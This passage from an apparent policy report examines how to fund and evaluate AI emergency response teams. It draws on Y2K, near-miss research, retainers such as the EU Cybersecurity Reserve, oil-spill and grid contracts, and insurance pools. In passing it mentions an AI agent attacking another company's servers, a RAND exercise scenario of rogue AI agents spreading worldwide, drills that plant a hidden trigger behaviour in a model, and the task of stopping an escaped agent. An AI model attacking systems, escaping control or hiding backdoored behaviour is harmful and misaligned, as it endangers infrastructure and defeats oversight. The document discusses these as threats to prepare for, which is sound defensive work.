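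Most of the money spent on the year 2000 problem went to repairs, which are prevention, and readiness to respond was a tiny part of the effort. The national information centre had about 175 to 200 staff, and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, used around 800 employees over the date change. The Senate Special Committee also partly credits standby staff and a switch to manual operation for the good results in countries that started late. So even if Quiggin is right about the repairs, the episode is weak evidence against response teams.

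He attributes the overspending to incentives. A manager who advised waiting would gain little if nothing broke, but if something did, colleagues would blame him and customers might sue. A manager who spent too much could always say that the spending had worked. In the voter studies, by contrast, officials gain little by preparing. The difference may be that the year 2000 problem had a fixed date and a fault that any juror could understand, and every computer had an owner. An AI emergency has no fixed date, and it may be unclear whose job it was to prepare.

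Quiggin recommends giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, and properly evaluating the spending afterwards. Both remedies would suit an AI response programme well. They are cheap, and they would make it harder for a team's supporters to treat every quiet year as a success.

### When nothing happens at all

The paradox concerns harm that preparation averted, but AI response teams will more often face years in which there was no harm to avert. In the earlier illustration, the chance of an emergency is 5% each year. If responders contain 80% of emergencies, then 100 typical years include 95 with no emergency, four with an emergency that responders contain, and one with serious harm. The public sees 99 quiet years, but the team prevented harm in only four of them.

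These two kinds of quiet year call for different evidence. After a contained attack, responders can publish what the attacker did, how they responded and where the attack was heading, as Hugging Face partly did in July. Readers can then judge how bad it might have been. In the other 95 years there is no attack to describe, so an excellent team and a hopeless one would have the same record.

A year may pass without an emergency because safeguards stopped one from starting. The people who built those safeguards could then claim credit, but a response team usually could not, unless attackers had held back because they expected the team to defeat them. A programme that pays for both prevention and response should therefore avoid using quiet years to justify its spending on response.

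### Why near misses reassure people

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Many man-made disasters, perhaps most, follow near misses, according to Tinsley, who studies how managers respond to risk. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they ought to be a good source of warnings, but people often take them as good news.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly lower after a failure. This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. An agency that judges managers this way will promote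 people who were lucky and will not learn from its near misses.

In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had participants run a simulated Mars rover and decide each day whether to risk damaging its wheels. Everyone received the same data on failures, and the students' pay depended on how they did. The group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often.

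The same pattern appears with more familiar dangers. In a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, described by Newswise, some participants learned they had escaped a flood by chance. They then chose less flood insurance than people without that history, and some chose none. In a second test, people who had been lucky before were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane, even when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. Experts in risk and natural disasters behaved much like the general public, so an AI team's expertise may not protect it from this mistake.

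In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, Dillon-Merrill suggests that a near miss changes how dangerous an event feels to people in these experiments, while their estimate of its likelihood stays about the same. If so, giving a budget committee better probability estimates may not help much.

The effect is less certain outside the laboratory. The participants already had data on the risk, so they learned little from a lucky escape, whereas a family whose house has survived three real storms has learned something about the house. Dillon-Merrill also cites a 1998 study of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Many residents left before the first, which missed them, but the unnecessary trip played only a minor part in their decisions about the second.

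*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost did. The reassuring view seems to come more naturally. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, gives the example of nurses who break infection rules many times without harm, conclude that the rules are forgiving, and then meet a patient with Ebola.

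Hugging Face's own staff stopped the break-in there, which is reassuring, but they had to improvise part of the response with spare machines that few other victims would have. A useful incident report would separate the defences that worked as designed from those that worked by luck, and assess how the same attack would have gone at a hospital. Someone outside the response team should check the findings, because a team that needs money has a reason to describe every incident as a near-disaster.

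### Evidence a team can collect in quiet years

Small incidents are the nearest thing to real emergencies. A team that helps a dozen companies a year with minor AI-related break-ins keeps its skills and can record how quickly it arrived, how long the repair took and what went wrong. Health responders get a lot of this practice. Hossain reports that Helen Clark, who co-chairs an independent panel on pandemic preparedness, said in October that the world had been responding to a health emergency about 70% of the time since the COVID-19 emergency. But small incidents probably resemble large ones only up to a point, because a team that is good at clearing one company's servers may never have had to choose between ten companies that need it on the same night.

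Comparisons between prepared and unprepared places are hard to interpret. The debate over the year 2000 computer bug relied on such a comparison, between the English-speaking countries and Italy, and people still disagree about what it means because the countries differed in other ways and helped one another.

A response programme could be designed to produce better evidence of its benefit. Suppose 200 water utilities want the team's help and it can take on only 100 in the first year. If it chose those 100 at random, the two groups should be alike in other respects. Researchers could then compare how long each group took to recover from ordinary intrusions, which happen often enough to provide data. They would have to allow for warnings that the team shares with everyone, because those would also make the unserved utilities safer and hide part of the benefit.

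Useful everyday work also lowers the cost of readiness. The illustrative team in the first section cost $20 million a year and averted $1 billion of damage in an emergency, so it paid for itself if the yearly chance of an emergency was above 2%. If the team also did $8 million worth of model testing that agencies would otherwise have bought elsewhere, readiness would cost only $12 million, and the break-even chance would fall to 1.2%. This saving depends on the team doing work that people would otherwise have paid for. Staff must also be able to drop that work at once when an emergency comes.

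The year 2000 effort had benefits that did not depend on whether the bug was dangerous. Many organisations made their first accurate list of their own computers, and some wrote down for the first time how their old systems worked. Quiggin thinks that, with more scepticism, a larger share of the money would have gone to general disaster preparedness. For AI, the same reasoning would favour spending on measures such as backup communications and practice in running pumps by hand, which would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a storm.

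### Grades and drills

Inspectors can grade readiness without waiting for an emergency. In 1999, US regulators inspected every bank, some 9,000 to 10,000 of them, and rated more than 99% satisfactory, according to a Federal Reserve governor's remarks reported in Michigan Public (2024). The banks came through the date change to 2000 well. But a grade that almost every bank gets gives a funder little help in deciding where to spend the next dollar, and it could equally mean that the test was easy.

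Some industries graded one another, which may be a better method. Banks graded telephone companies, and telephone companies graded the power industry. Each wanted an honest answer because its own business would stop if the industry it graded failed. The hospitals and utilities that would call an AI response team could grade it for the same reason.

Drills test people as well as equipment. The national information centre for the year 2000 ran into problems when it rehearsed its reporting system in December 1999, but it still had weeks to fix them, and it worked well on the night. A drill that exposes a fault has done its job, though it may embarrass the people who run it. If a funder punishes them for bad results, they will soon report only good ones.

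RAND's Day After AGI exercises are an example from AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though definitions vary.) *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, robots, water and power, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the advisers learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading around the world.

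The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if it was behind the attack, but wanted its help in locking down networks if the cause was a rogue AI. They thought it would be very difficult to do both, so they asked for a way to trace such attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Players in all four runs wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems but did not know whether the government could do it.

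An exercise like this is a good way to find gaps, some of which, such as the lack of a list of what to unplug first, would cost little to close. It is much weaker evidence of how ready the government is. Notetakers recorded the discussion, but nobody scored it. The organisers had written an attack that would overwhelm almost any government, so unsurprisingly many players thought current capabilities were insufficient. About two-thirds of the 50 places also went to analysts from RAND and other research organisations, who would not be making these decisions.

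In later runs, RAND may test whether being able to trace the attack helps players. If enough groups played with and without that ability, and the scenario otherwise stayed the same, the exercise would begin to measure what the ability is worth.

A graded drill needs a task with a known answer. For the electricity grid scenario described earlier, organisers could plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask the team to find what triggers it. They should also include some clean models, or a team that always reported sabotage would get full marks. They could start the drill without warning at two in the morning and time how long the team takes to reach an official who can sign a contract, and how long it takes to get records from a cloud provider. A team funded by donations, such as Sentinel, has to raise money for these drills as well as for salaries.

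Even a perfect drill record leaves a lot of doubt. A team that would fail one drill in four still has about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row (0.75^10). Ten passes are good evidence that a team has some competence, but they can't show that it is reliable. Few teams will run that many full drills before the technology changes.

Drills also cannot show how likely an emergency is, which is *p* in the break-even test from the first section. They can improve the estimate of *L*, the loss that responders would avert, but they may also distort it, because drill writers and planners tend to imagine the same emergency. British planners could have run a flawless influenza drill and still been unprepared for the way COVID-19 spread. Companies may also hand over their logs more readily in a drill than in a real emergency, when those logs could be used in court.

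### How quickly AI readiness goes out of date

A 20-year-old flood plan can still work if the river has not moved, but parts of an AI response plan can stop working within months as developers replace their models. A new model may have abilities that the team has never seen an attacker use. Its safeguards may block requests that the old model's safeguards allowed, as Hugging Face's responders discovered during an attack. A downloadable model that the team vetted in January may be too weak by autumn to analyse what a newer model has done.

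Preparing for the year 2000 computer bug was easier in this respect, because the bug stayed the same while people worked on it. Even so, the Senate Special Committee found that most information about which systems were ready was out of date as soon as it was published.

RAND set its scenario only 12 to 18 months ahead because AI was improving so quickly, and asked players to assume that technology would otherwise be much the same. That period has passed, and it included the July break-in, in which an AI agent attacked another company's servers, though on a far smaller scale than in the exercise. Anyone running the scenario today would have to rewrite it.

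How often a team should practise depends on how quickly its plan goes out of date. Nobody has a good figure for this, but suppose a tenth of the plan's technical steps stop working each month.

| Months since the last check | Steps that still work |
|---|---|
| 3 | 73% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 12 | 28% |

A team that drilled once a year would start each drill with a mostly broken plan. The plan might have been in that condition for half the year without the team knowing, while the last good grade was still on file. Testing every three months would keep about three-quarters of the steps working, but the drills would cost roughly four times as much.

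Other parts of readiness last much longer. A law that lets an official order a shutdown still applies after a developer releases a new model, and so does an agreement about which agency leads. Phone numbers need checking a few times a year. Knowledge of the newest models and access to them go out of date fastest. If a funder pays to set up a team and then covers only its salaries, within a year or two the team will be prepared for models that attackers no longer use.

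## Could retainers keep responders available?

Knowledge of AI models goes out of date quickly, so it helps if responders have everyday jobs that keep them current. Most people with this knowledge already have employers, but a retainer could keep them on call. A retainer is a contract that pays a responder a fixed fee for being available and a further fee if they are called in. Governments and companies use retainers or similar arrangements to prepare for cyberattacks, oil spills, power shortages and pandemics.

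Retainers cost far less than full-time teams when emergencies are rare, and they should work well for AI-assisted attacks that an ordinary security firm can handle. But a client can pay the fee for years without finding out whether the responder would come, and in several emergencies much of the promised capacity failed to appear. Retainers look weaker for an emergency caused by a leading AI model, because most of the people who understand the model work for its developer or a rival.

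### How the contract works

Suppose a water company pays a security firm $50,000 a year. The firm agrees to answer its phone at any hour, to have an engineer working on an incident within four hours, and to charge a fixed daily rate after that. The contract also specifies who can authorise the work, what the engineers may see and who pays if they break something. The two companies practise together once or twice a year so the engineers get to know the water company's systems. If the firm misses the four-hour deadline, it returns part of the fee or pays a penalty.

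Response time needs a careful definition, because the clock could stop when somebody answers the phone, when one engineer logs in, or when the whole team is at work. A firm that advertises a one-hour response may promise only that somebody will answer the phone within that hour.

Much of a retainer's value comes from completing the procurement before a crisis. In 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, urgently needed to hire responders for Moldova, which had an election in September, and for Ukraine, which had suddenly lost other support. ENISA (2026) says a standard purchase typically takes eight months, so it used an emergency procedure that skips open competition. It hired a Spanish firm for Moldova for €115,300, according to its *Annual List of Contractors 2025* (2026). Four firms bid for the Ukrainian work, worth an estimated €250,000, but ENISA closed the procedure without choosing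 any of them.

### What the client saves

Suppose a government wants to be able to call on twenty AI specialists. Employing them full time at $300,000 each costs $6 million a year. Paying each of them a $30,000 availability fee costs $600,000. If they also earn $3,000 a day when called, a 60-day emergency adds

20 × 60 × $3,000 = $3.6 million.

With *n* such emergencies a year, the retainer costs $0.6 million + *n* × $3.6 million, which reaches $6 million when *n* is 1.5.

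| 60-day emergencies in a year | Full-time team | Retainer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.0 million | $0.6 million |
| 1 | $6.0 million | $4.2 million |
| 2 | $6.0 million | $7.8 million |

At a 5% yearly chance of an emergency, the retainer without practice drills costs an average of $780,000 a year, about an eighth of the payroll. Four two-day drills a year at the daily rate would add $480,000, bringing the average to $1.26 million.

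The retainer is still $4.74 million a year cheaper, but it is better value only if the specialists do the job nearly as well. With one emergency every twenty years on average, the government saves about $95 million per emergency. Suppose a full-time team would avert $1 billion of damage. If retained specialists arrive a day later, know the government's systems less well and avert only $900 million, the full-time team is slightly better value.

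If the full-time staff spend half their time on model testing that the government would otherwise have bought, keeping them ready costs only $3 million a year. The value of the retained team's response would then have to be within about $35 million of theirs. Retainers therefore suit emergencies where a short delay does little harm or the work is similar from one client to the next.

### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

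The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is probably the best existing model for an AI response retainer. ENISA signs contracts with private security firms, and governments can ask for their help after a serious attack on, for example, a hospital or power company. EU taxpayers pay for it. The European Commission is contributing €36 million over three years, or about €440,000 a year per member state if split equally. By June 2026 the Reserve had 47 approved providers, as Poireault reported in *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (2026). All of them had passed a check on who owns them.

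The Reserve became fully operational at the start of 2026, but outsiders know little about its performance since. ENISA will not disclose what the Reserve has done or for whom, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. The best evidence is from 2025, when an earlier ENISA scheme still provided most of the support. All 27 member states and Moldova had access to a retainer that year, and the agency ran numerous exercises to practise calling in the firms, according to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026).

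ENISA counted 145 services in 2025, of which 16 were incident response retainers and 129 were preparedness work. The retainers were called out to real incidents only four times. More than half of the services were penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a client's systems to find weak points. The mix had been similar since January 2023, with about 300 penetration tests and 30 retainers among some 500 services, according to ENISA (2026).

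Users rated the incident response service 5 out of 5, which is encouraging, but four incidents is a very small sample. ENISA had also listed timely support as a measure of success but published no separate result for it.

The Reserve makes sensible use of idle capacity. The European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) requires firms to convert unused response time into related preparedness services, such as training or exercises. Taxpayers therefore get a useful service even in a quiet year, and the engineers get to know organisations they may later have to help. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell how much it costs to keep responders available. ENISA lists 2025 contracts worth about €640,000 for Slovakia and €89,400 for Cyprus, but each total combines preparedness and response.

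Speed is the Reserve's main weakness as a model for AI. The law gives ENISA up to 48 hours to decide on a government's request. Engineers could start work later still, because firms must be able to help "within a short timeframe", which the law does not define. In a weekend attack like the one on Hugging Face, a request sent on Friday night could legally go unanswered until Sunday night. ENISA may well answer much faster in practice, but a contract for AI emergencies should require a faster answer.

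The Reserve also shows that running a retainer requires permanent staff. ENISA has four permanent posts for this work and pays for about nine more people with temporary funding. It reports that short contracts have led to high turnover and made senior people hard to recruit. A government that retained outside AI specialists but had no stable staff could lose track of whom to call.

### Making the polluter hold the contract

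Since 1990, American law has required shipping companies to arrange their own oil spill responders before a spill happens. The owner must ensure "by contract or other means" that private staff and equipment are available for a worst-case spill, according to a U.S. Coast Guard circular. The text of the law, in OpenJurist's *33 USC 1321*, defines the worst case for a ship as the loss of its entire cargo in bad weather.

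The regulations require a contract with a spill responder to identify particular people and equipment, and to guarantee that they will reach a stated area within a stated time, according to a copy of the rule on OMB.report. Owners also have to list where the equipment is stored and who made it, unless the Coast Guard has already evaluated the contractor, according to the version on CustomsMobile. The plan must name somebody with full authority to start the clean-up, so that responders do not have to wait for approval from head office.

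This duty largely prevents free riding among shippers, because a company can't undercut its rivals by going without a responder. It also gives responders a steady income in years without a large spill. Mondaq's *Is Your Oil Spill Response Contractor Classified By The USCG?* points out that few shippers could afford to keep enough equipment everywhere they sail. They share contractors instead. One of the largest, MSRC, charges tanker fleets an annual fee that includes support for drills. MSRC tells customers that whoever names it in a response plan accepts all responsibility for doing so.

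Responders on retainer have a mixed record when called. MSRC advertises that it never fails to respond effectively, and that the Coast Guard sometimes brings it in because the responders named in a shipper's plan could not do the job. A company's praise for itself is weak evidence, but the second claim suggests that some shippers' contracts meet the rules without securing responders who can do the work.

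At the time of the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, BP's response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, required by similar rules for offshore drilling, listed contractors able to skim nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, about nine times the average flow from the broken well. The US government later estimated that skimmers had recovered only about 3% of the oil. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because the oil rose from a well a mile down and much of it never formed a layer thick enough to skim. But BP's figure was also based on what the machines could do in good conditions. A promise to supply twenty AI specialists could be just as misleading if nobody checked what they could do against an unfamiliar model.

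### Power plants that did not start

The electricity industry has tested paying for availability on a much larger scale. PJM, which runs the power grid in 13 eastern and midwestern US states and the District of Columbia, pays power plants to be available as well as for the electricity they produce. A plant that fails in an emergency must pay a heavy charge, with very few exceptions, according to a filing by PJM (2023).

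A severe winter storm hit the region on 23 December 2022. At the worst point, 24% of PJM's generating capacity was unexpectedly offline, Utility Dive reported. Most of the plants had broken down, probably because of the cold, and some could not get gas. PJM (2023) counted about 57 gigawatts as unavailable for the morning peak on 24 December, including plants that started late and reservoirs that could not be refilled.

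Companies that had agreed to cut their customers' electricity use did worse than the power plants. They told PJM that they could save 7,400 megawatts on 24 December but delivered 2,400, less than a third.

PJM nevertheless avoided blackouts, and even sent power to neighbouring grids that were having them. A retainer scheme can survive many failures if it has bought more capacity than it needs. A scheme that needed twenty AI specialists, and expected a quarter of those it signed up not to come, would have to sign up 27. PJM considered a similar correction after the storm, under which the simpler kind of gas turbine would count for only 63% of its nominal capacity in winter. By the following winter it had also improved how it scheduled plants and how they reported problems, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024).

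Spare capacity gives less protection when one cause disables much of it at once, as the cold did. If AI responders all relied on the same few commercial models, safeguards like those that hampered Hugging Face would probably block every team at the same time. A contract could require each team to keep a tested model on its own machines.

### Why penalties are not enough

The plants that failed in the storm owed about $1.8 billion. PJM charged roughly 750 of them, and their bill came to 83% of what they had earned that year for being available. Plants that had produced more than they promised were due to receive the money as a bonus.

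PJM had difficulty collecting the penalties. It billed them in monthly instalments, and by July 2023 the share going unpaid had reached 8.5%, according to PJM (2023). Many owners complained to the federal energy regulator, which approved a settlement between PJM and 81 other parties in December 2023, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Info*.

A penalty of this size would hardly deter a firm that expects to be called once in twenty years. Suppose a response firm receives $600,000 a year in availability fees and must spend $400,000 of it to keep its team ready. A dishonest firm could take the fees and skip the preparation. If the penalty were 83% of a year's fees, about $500,000, and the chance of a call in any year were 5%, the expected penalty would be only $25,000 a year, compared with the $400,000 the firm would save by cheating.

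To remove the temptation, the penalty must be larger than the saving divided by the chance of being caught:

$400,000 / 0.05 = $8 million.

A small firm could not pay a penalty that large and would go bankrupt. But if the client also ran one unannounced test a year, and the test always exposed an unprepared team, a penalty of a little over $400,000 would be enough. The test has to be unannounced because a firm that knows the date can hire people just for that day.

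Most response firms want to keep their clients and reputations, so fewer would cheat than the arithmetic suggests. The more common problem is probably a firm that prepares well in its first year and then lets its training lapse when no one calls, which surprise tests would also catch.

### A factory that was ready on paper

Governments also pay vaccine manufacturers to stay ready for a pandemic. Under a scheme called EU FAB, the European Commission signed contracts in 2023 that reserve capacity for up to 325 million doses a year. The contracts cost up to €160 million a year, or about €0.50 per dose of capacity. The manufacturers have to keep their factories, staff and supplies ready, but no pandemic has tested this arrangement yet.

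An earlier American scheme went badly when the government needed it. In 2012 the US health department contracted Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company, to maintain a factory in Baltimore that could switch to making pandemic vaccines at short notice. In 2020 the department committed another $628 million, mostly to reserve manufacturing capacity for COVID-19. That year, inspectors and government advisers warned that Emergent had too few trained staff and weak quality controls.

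Emergent later made vaccines for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca in the same factory. In early 2021, material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses. Regulators stopped production for months, and congressional investigators later found that Emergent's failures had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses. The government ended the agreement in November 2021.

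The Baltimore factory had little experience of making vaccines at anywhere near this scale, so the retainer had paid for a building and equipment but not a practised workforce. The warnings had little effect, presumably because the government had no other factory to use by then. An inspection is much more useful while the client still has time to replace the supplier. A client with an AI team on retainer would therefore need to act on a failed test in a quiet year, even if the contract had two years left.

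### When every client calls at once

A retained team earns more by signing more clients, and in ordinary years nobody notices if it has signed too many. The danger is that one event could lead many clients to call the same responders at once.

Suppose a team has 100 clients, can help one at a time, and spends 60 days on each emergency. Each client has a 1% chance of an emergency in any year, so the team can expect about one call a year. If the emergencies are unrelated, roughly one caller in seven will find the team busy. If instead a single event strikes ten clients on the same night once every ten years, the average is still one call a year, but nine out of ten callers will get no help.

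Spill responders can share their equipment among many shippers because tankers rarely have accidents on the same day. Cyberattacks are more likely to come in groups, since attackers can use the same flaw wherever they find it. AI could make the groups larger if hundreds of organisations run agents built on one model with a hidden fault.

The EU's contracts already carry some risk that several countries will need the same firm at once. In 2025 the security firm Reversec held ENISA's contracts for Denmark, Finland and Sweden, and Airbus Protect held those for Austria, France, Germany and Luxembourg. An attack that spread across the Nordic countries could therefore have left Reversec with three urgent requests. A more recent ENISA tender offers up to €18 million over four years for three firms to cover nine member states. ENISA might be able to move work to other approved firms, but their private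 clients could need help at the same time.

The European Union law does at least set an order of priority for requests. ENISA must weigh how severe each incident is, how important the affected organisation is, and whether the incident could spread to other countries. If two requests rank equally, one from a member state takes priority over one from an EU institution or a country outside the EU. Clear rules prevent arguments during an emergency, but they don't increase the number of engineers available.

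A client could protect itself better by limiting how many others the team may serve. For example, the contract might allow no more than ten clients for each group of five specialists, and count only clients who use different AI models and cloud providers. The fee would rise because fewer clients would share the cost. A cheaper option is to make the firm disclose how many clients it has and how many it could help in the same week. Some clients would then pay more for a team with fewer commitments.

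### Retaining AI specialists

Suitable retainers for AI-assisted attacks on ordinary computers are already on sale. Security firms such as CrowdStrike and Mandiant offer incident response on retainer and also test clients' AI systems. A hospital with one of these contracts should get competent help removing an intruder, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. Governments could require AI expertise when they renew such contracts, which would be much quicker than building a new organisation.

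These firms would have more trouble if the fault lay inside a leading model. They might need its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or records of how the developer trained it. Only the developer can supply those. Mandiant also belongs to Google, so a victim of a faulty Google model could be relying on a Google subsidiary to investigate.

Hiring AI companies' researchers directly would bring in more expertise but worsen the conflicts of interest. An OpenAI engineer investigating an OpenAI model would know where to look, but the findings could expose the engineer's employer to lawsuits. A Google engineer would have less reason to hide a fault but would see a competitor's secrets. The EU's law requires Reserve firms to show that their governance is unlikely to create conflicts of interest. An AI retainer with the same rule might have to exclude many of the best-informed people.

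One remedy is to bar responders from leading an investigation of their own employer's model. The developer's staff would explain the system and provide access, while independent specialists decided what to shut down and what to tell the public. But this works only once the responders know whose model is involved. In the first days after the Hugging Face break-in, they could have included people from OpenAI without anyone realising those people had a conflict of interest.

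An availability fee also cannot guarantee that an employer will release its researchers for emergency work, and LawAI expects AI companies to resist. The contract should therefore be with both the researchers and their employer, which can free them from other work. Even then, a company with billions of dollars in revenue might rather pay a penalty of a few million than lose its best security researchers during an emergency of its own.

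Retainers are more promising for people outside the leading companies, such as university researchers, independent model testers and recent former employees. They have fewer conflicts of interest, though they know less about the newest systems. A government could partly make up for this by arranging access for them in advance. Each developer would agree to answer calls at night, preserve its records and provide a version of its model whose safeguards do not block the analysis of an attack. The specialists would use that access in their drills to find problems such as an expired password or a missing signature before an emergency.

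Voluntary agreements may be enough at first, but the oil industry's experience suggests that a legal duty would be more reliable. A legislature could require each large AI developer to keep independent responders under contract. The hard part would be deciding how much capacity to require. A regulator can work out a tanker's worst possible spill from the size of its cargo, but nobody has a similar measure for an AI model. The regulator might do better to specify a task, such as finding and stopping every copy of an escaped agent on ten customers' networks within a day, and then test the responders on it without notice.

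A duty of this kind could quickly run into a shortage of qualified people. If six developers each had to retain twenty independent specialists, they would need 120, and it is unclear whether that many exist. If all six shared one team of twenty, each would pay about $210,000 in an average year, using the figures above. But a flaw common to several of their models could leave most of the developers waiting for the same team.

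## Could AI companies share the cost through an insurance-like pool?

If six developers shared one response team, they would need rules for splitting the bill and keeping every company from leaving. A risk pool could provide those rules. All its members pay in regularly, and the few who suffer a loss draw on the fund. But insurance pays money after a loss, so a water company with a $50 million policy may still have nobody to call when an attack shuts down its pumps.

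A pool keeps responders ready only if it spends part of its income on them. American nuclear operators do something close to this, and the largest AI developers could probably afford to copy them. But the developers have little reason to do so voluntarily, because each would prefer to let the others pay. A pool would also be weakest in a disaster that struck all its members at once.

### How the money moves

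Most insurance is funded by premiums, which members pay every year whether or not anything happens. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in any year. On average, ten companies will have a loss, for a total of $100 million, so each company owes $100,000 a year plus something for running costs and bad years. If the losses are unrelated, the total will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. The pool can therefore promise to pay nearly every claim while holding a modest reserve.

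A retrospective assessment is a payment that members owe only after a loss. Members keep their money in quiet years, and the pool doesn't need a large reserve. But some members may be unable or unwilling to pay when billed, as some power plant owners were after the 2022 winter storm.

Pools also differ in how they decide what to pay. An ordinary insurer sends someone to assess the policyholder's losses, which can take months. Some policies instead pay a set amount when a measurement, such as wind speed, crosses a threshold. This is much faster, but the measurement may not match the damage. For example, a town with a policy based on wind speed gets nothing if it floods in a light wind.

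None of these arrangements pays anyone to be on call. But an insurer can have a stronger reason than any one customer to employ responders. If it covers 100 companies, it pays the claims of all 100, so it saves money whenever a team stops an attack on one company from spreading to the others. London's fire insurers ran their own fire brigades for this reason. In 1833, ten of them merged their brigades into one, which also fought fires in uninsured buildings because the flames could spread. After a huge warehouse fire in 1861, the insurers told the government they could no longer do the job, and a public brigade took over in 1866.

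Cyber insurers already do a weaker version of this by approving panels of response firms in advance, so customers don't have to find one during a crisis. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers set up similar panels for AI incidents and encourage new response firms where none exist. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the advice seems sound. However, a firm on the panel may be busy with another customer unless the insurer also pays an availability fee.

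### What nuclear operators share

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up the best-known American pool for rare disasters. A nuclear operator buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site. The premium averages about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the US nuclear regulator. If an accident does more damage than that, every operator owes a retrospective assessment of up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, no matter whose reactor failed. The pool has 95 reactors, so this second layer can supply

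95 × $158 million ≈ $15.0 billion.

A surcharge of up to 5% could add about $750 million, bringing the total to just over $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle any damage beyond that. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as the industry insuring itself.

The first layer worked well after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Insurance money was ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left. The insurers paid about $71 million of the $140 million available, although the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. The money helped families quickly, but it did not help bring the reactor under control.

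The second layer is untested, because no accident has been costly enough to need it. Federal rules also limit each assessment to about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. An AI response team could not hire anyone based on a promise of later payment.

Whatever readiness the nuclear industry has comes from separate arrangements. In the year of the accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit and grade each plant about every two years. The operators' chief executives receive the grades and can see which of their peers are doing badly. The grades also affect what a plant pays to insure its own property. The regulator requires at least $1.06 billion of this insurance at each site, and the only provider is a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. The mutual accepts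 only members of the institute. Trout and colleagues consider the mutual critical to the industry's success in policing itself.

Inspection mostly prevents accidents, but American nuclear operators also share the cost of responding to them. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, they jointly paid for two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can send pumps and generators to any US plant within 24 hours. This is probably the closest existing parallel to a shared AI response team, because the equipment sits idle in ordinary years and every operator helps pay for it. The operators acted partly because the regulator had ordered every plant to arrange for outside equipment.

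### Payouts that depend on a measurement

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how badly a payout trigger based on measurements can suit an emergency. The bank launched the bonds in 2017 to get money quickly to the poorest countries during an outbreak. Investors earned high interest, which donor governments helped pay. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the investors lost some or all of their money and the countries received it.

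China reported the first cases of what became COVID-19 on 31 December 2019. The last condition, on how fast cases were growing in lower-income countries, was met on 31 March, according to Devex's *A 'hunger pandemic,' ODA levels in flux*. An outside firm had to confirm this and did so on 16 April, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. On 27 April a committee divided the money among 64 countries. They had received all of it by 30 September, the World Bank (2020) reported, nine months after the outbreak began.

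The amount was small as well. The bonds and some related contracts put $425 million of investors' money at risk. Artemis, a news service that covers this market, explains that the safer class could lose only 16.67% of its value to a coronavirus, while the riskier class could lose everything:

16.67% × $275 million + 100% × $150 million ≈ $196 million.

That came to about $3 million per country.

The timing is partly defensible, because the decision to pay came before most of the poorest countries' outbreaks had grown large. When the final condition was met, these countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world's total. But many of them could test very few people, and they needed the money most while cases were still few. The bonds had also failed to pay out for an earlier Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and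 2020, because too few people died in a second country. The World Bank closed the scheme in April 2021.

Measured triggers work better for storms and earthquakes. In 2007, Caribbean governments set up a joint catastrophe pool that bases payouts on data such as wind speed and the strength of shaking, and aims to pay within 14 days. It paid Haiti about $8 million within two weeks of the 2010 earthquake, which helped a government that had lost many of its buildings to keep working. The payment covered about 0.1% of the nearly $8 billion in damage. The pool can afford its payouts partly because one storm seldom hits more than a few of its members.

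The Red Cross's international federation keeps an emergency fund that gives national societies cash within days of a disaster, and it uses insurance to top up the fund. Since 2023, insurers have agreed to add up to 20 million Swiss francs if the fund's grants for natural disasters exceed 33 million in a year. The payout depends on how much the fund has granted rather than on measurements of wind or rain, which could be wrong. An AI response fund could copy this arrangement, using ordinary cash for the first emergency of a year and insurance for a second or third. But the Red Cross relies on branches and volunteers who are in place before the money arrives, and somebody would similarly have to employ AI responders in advance.

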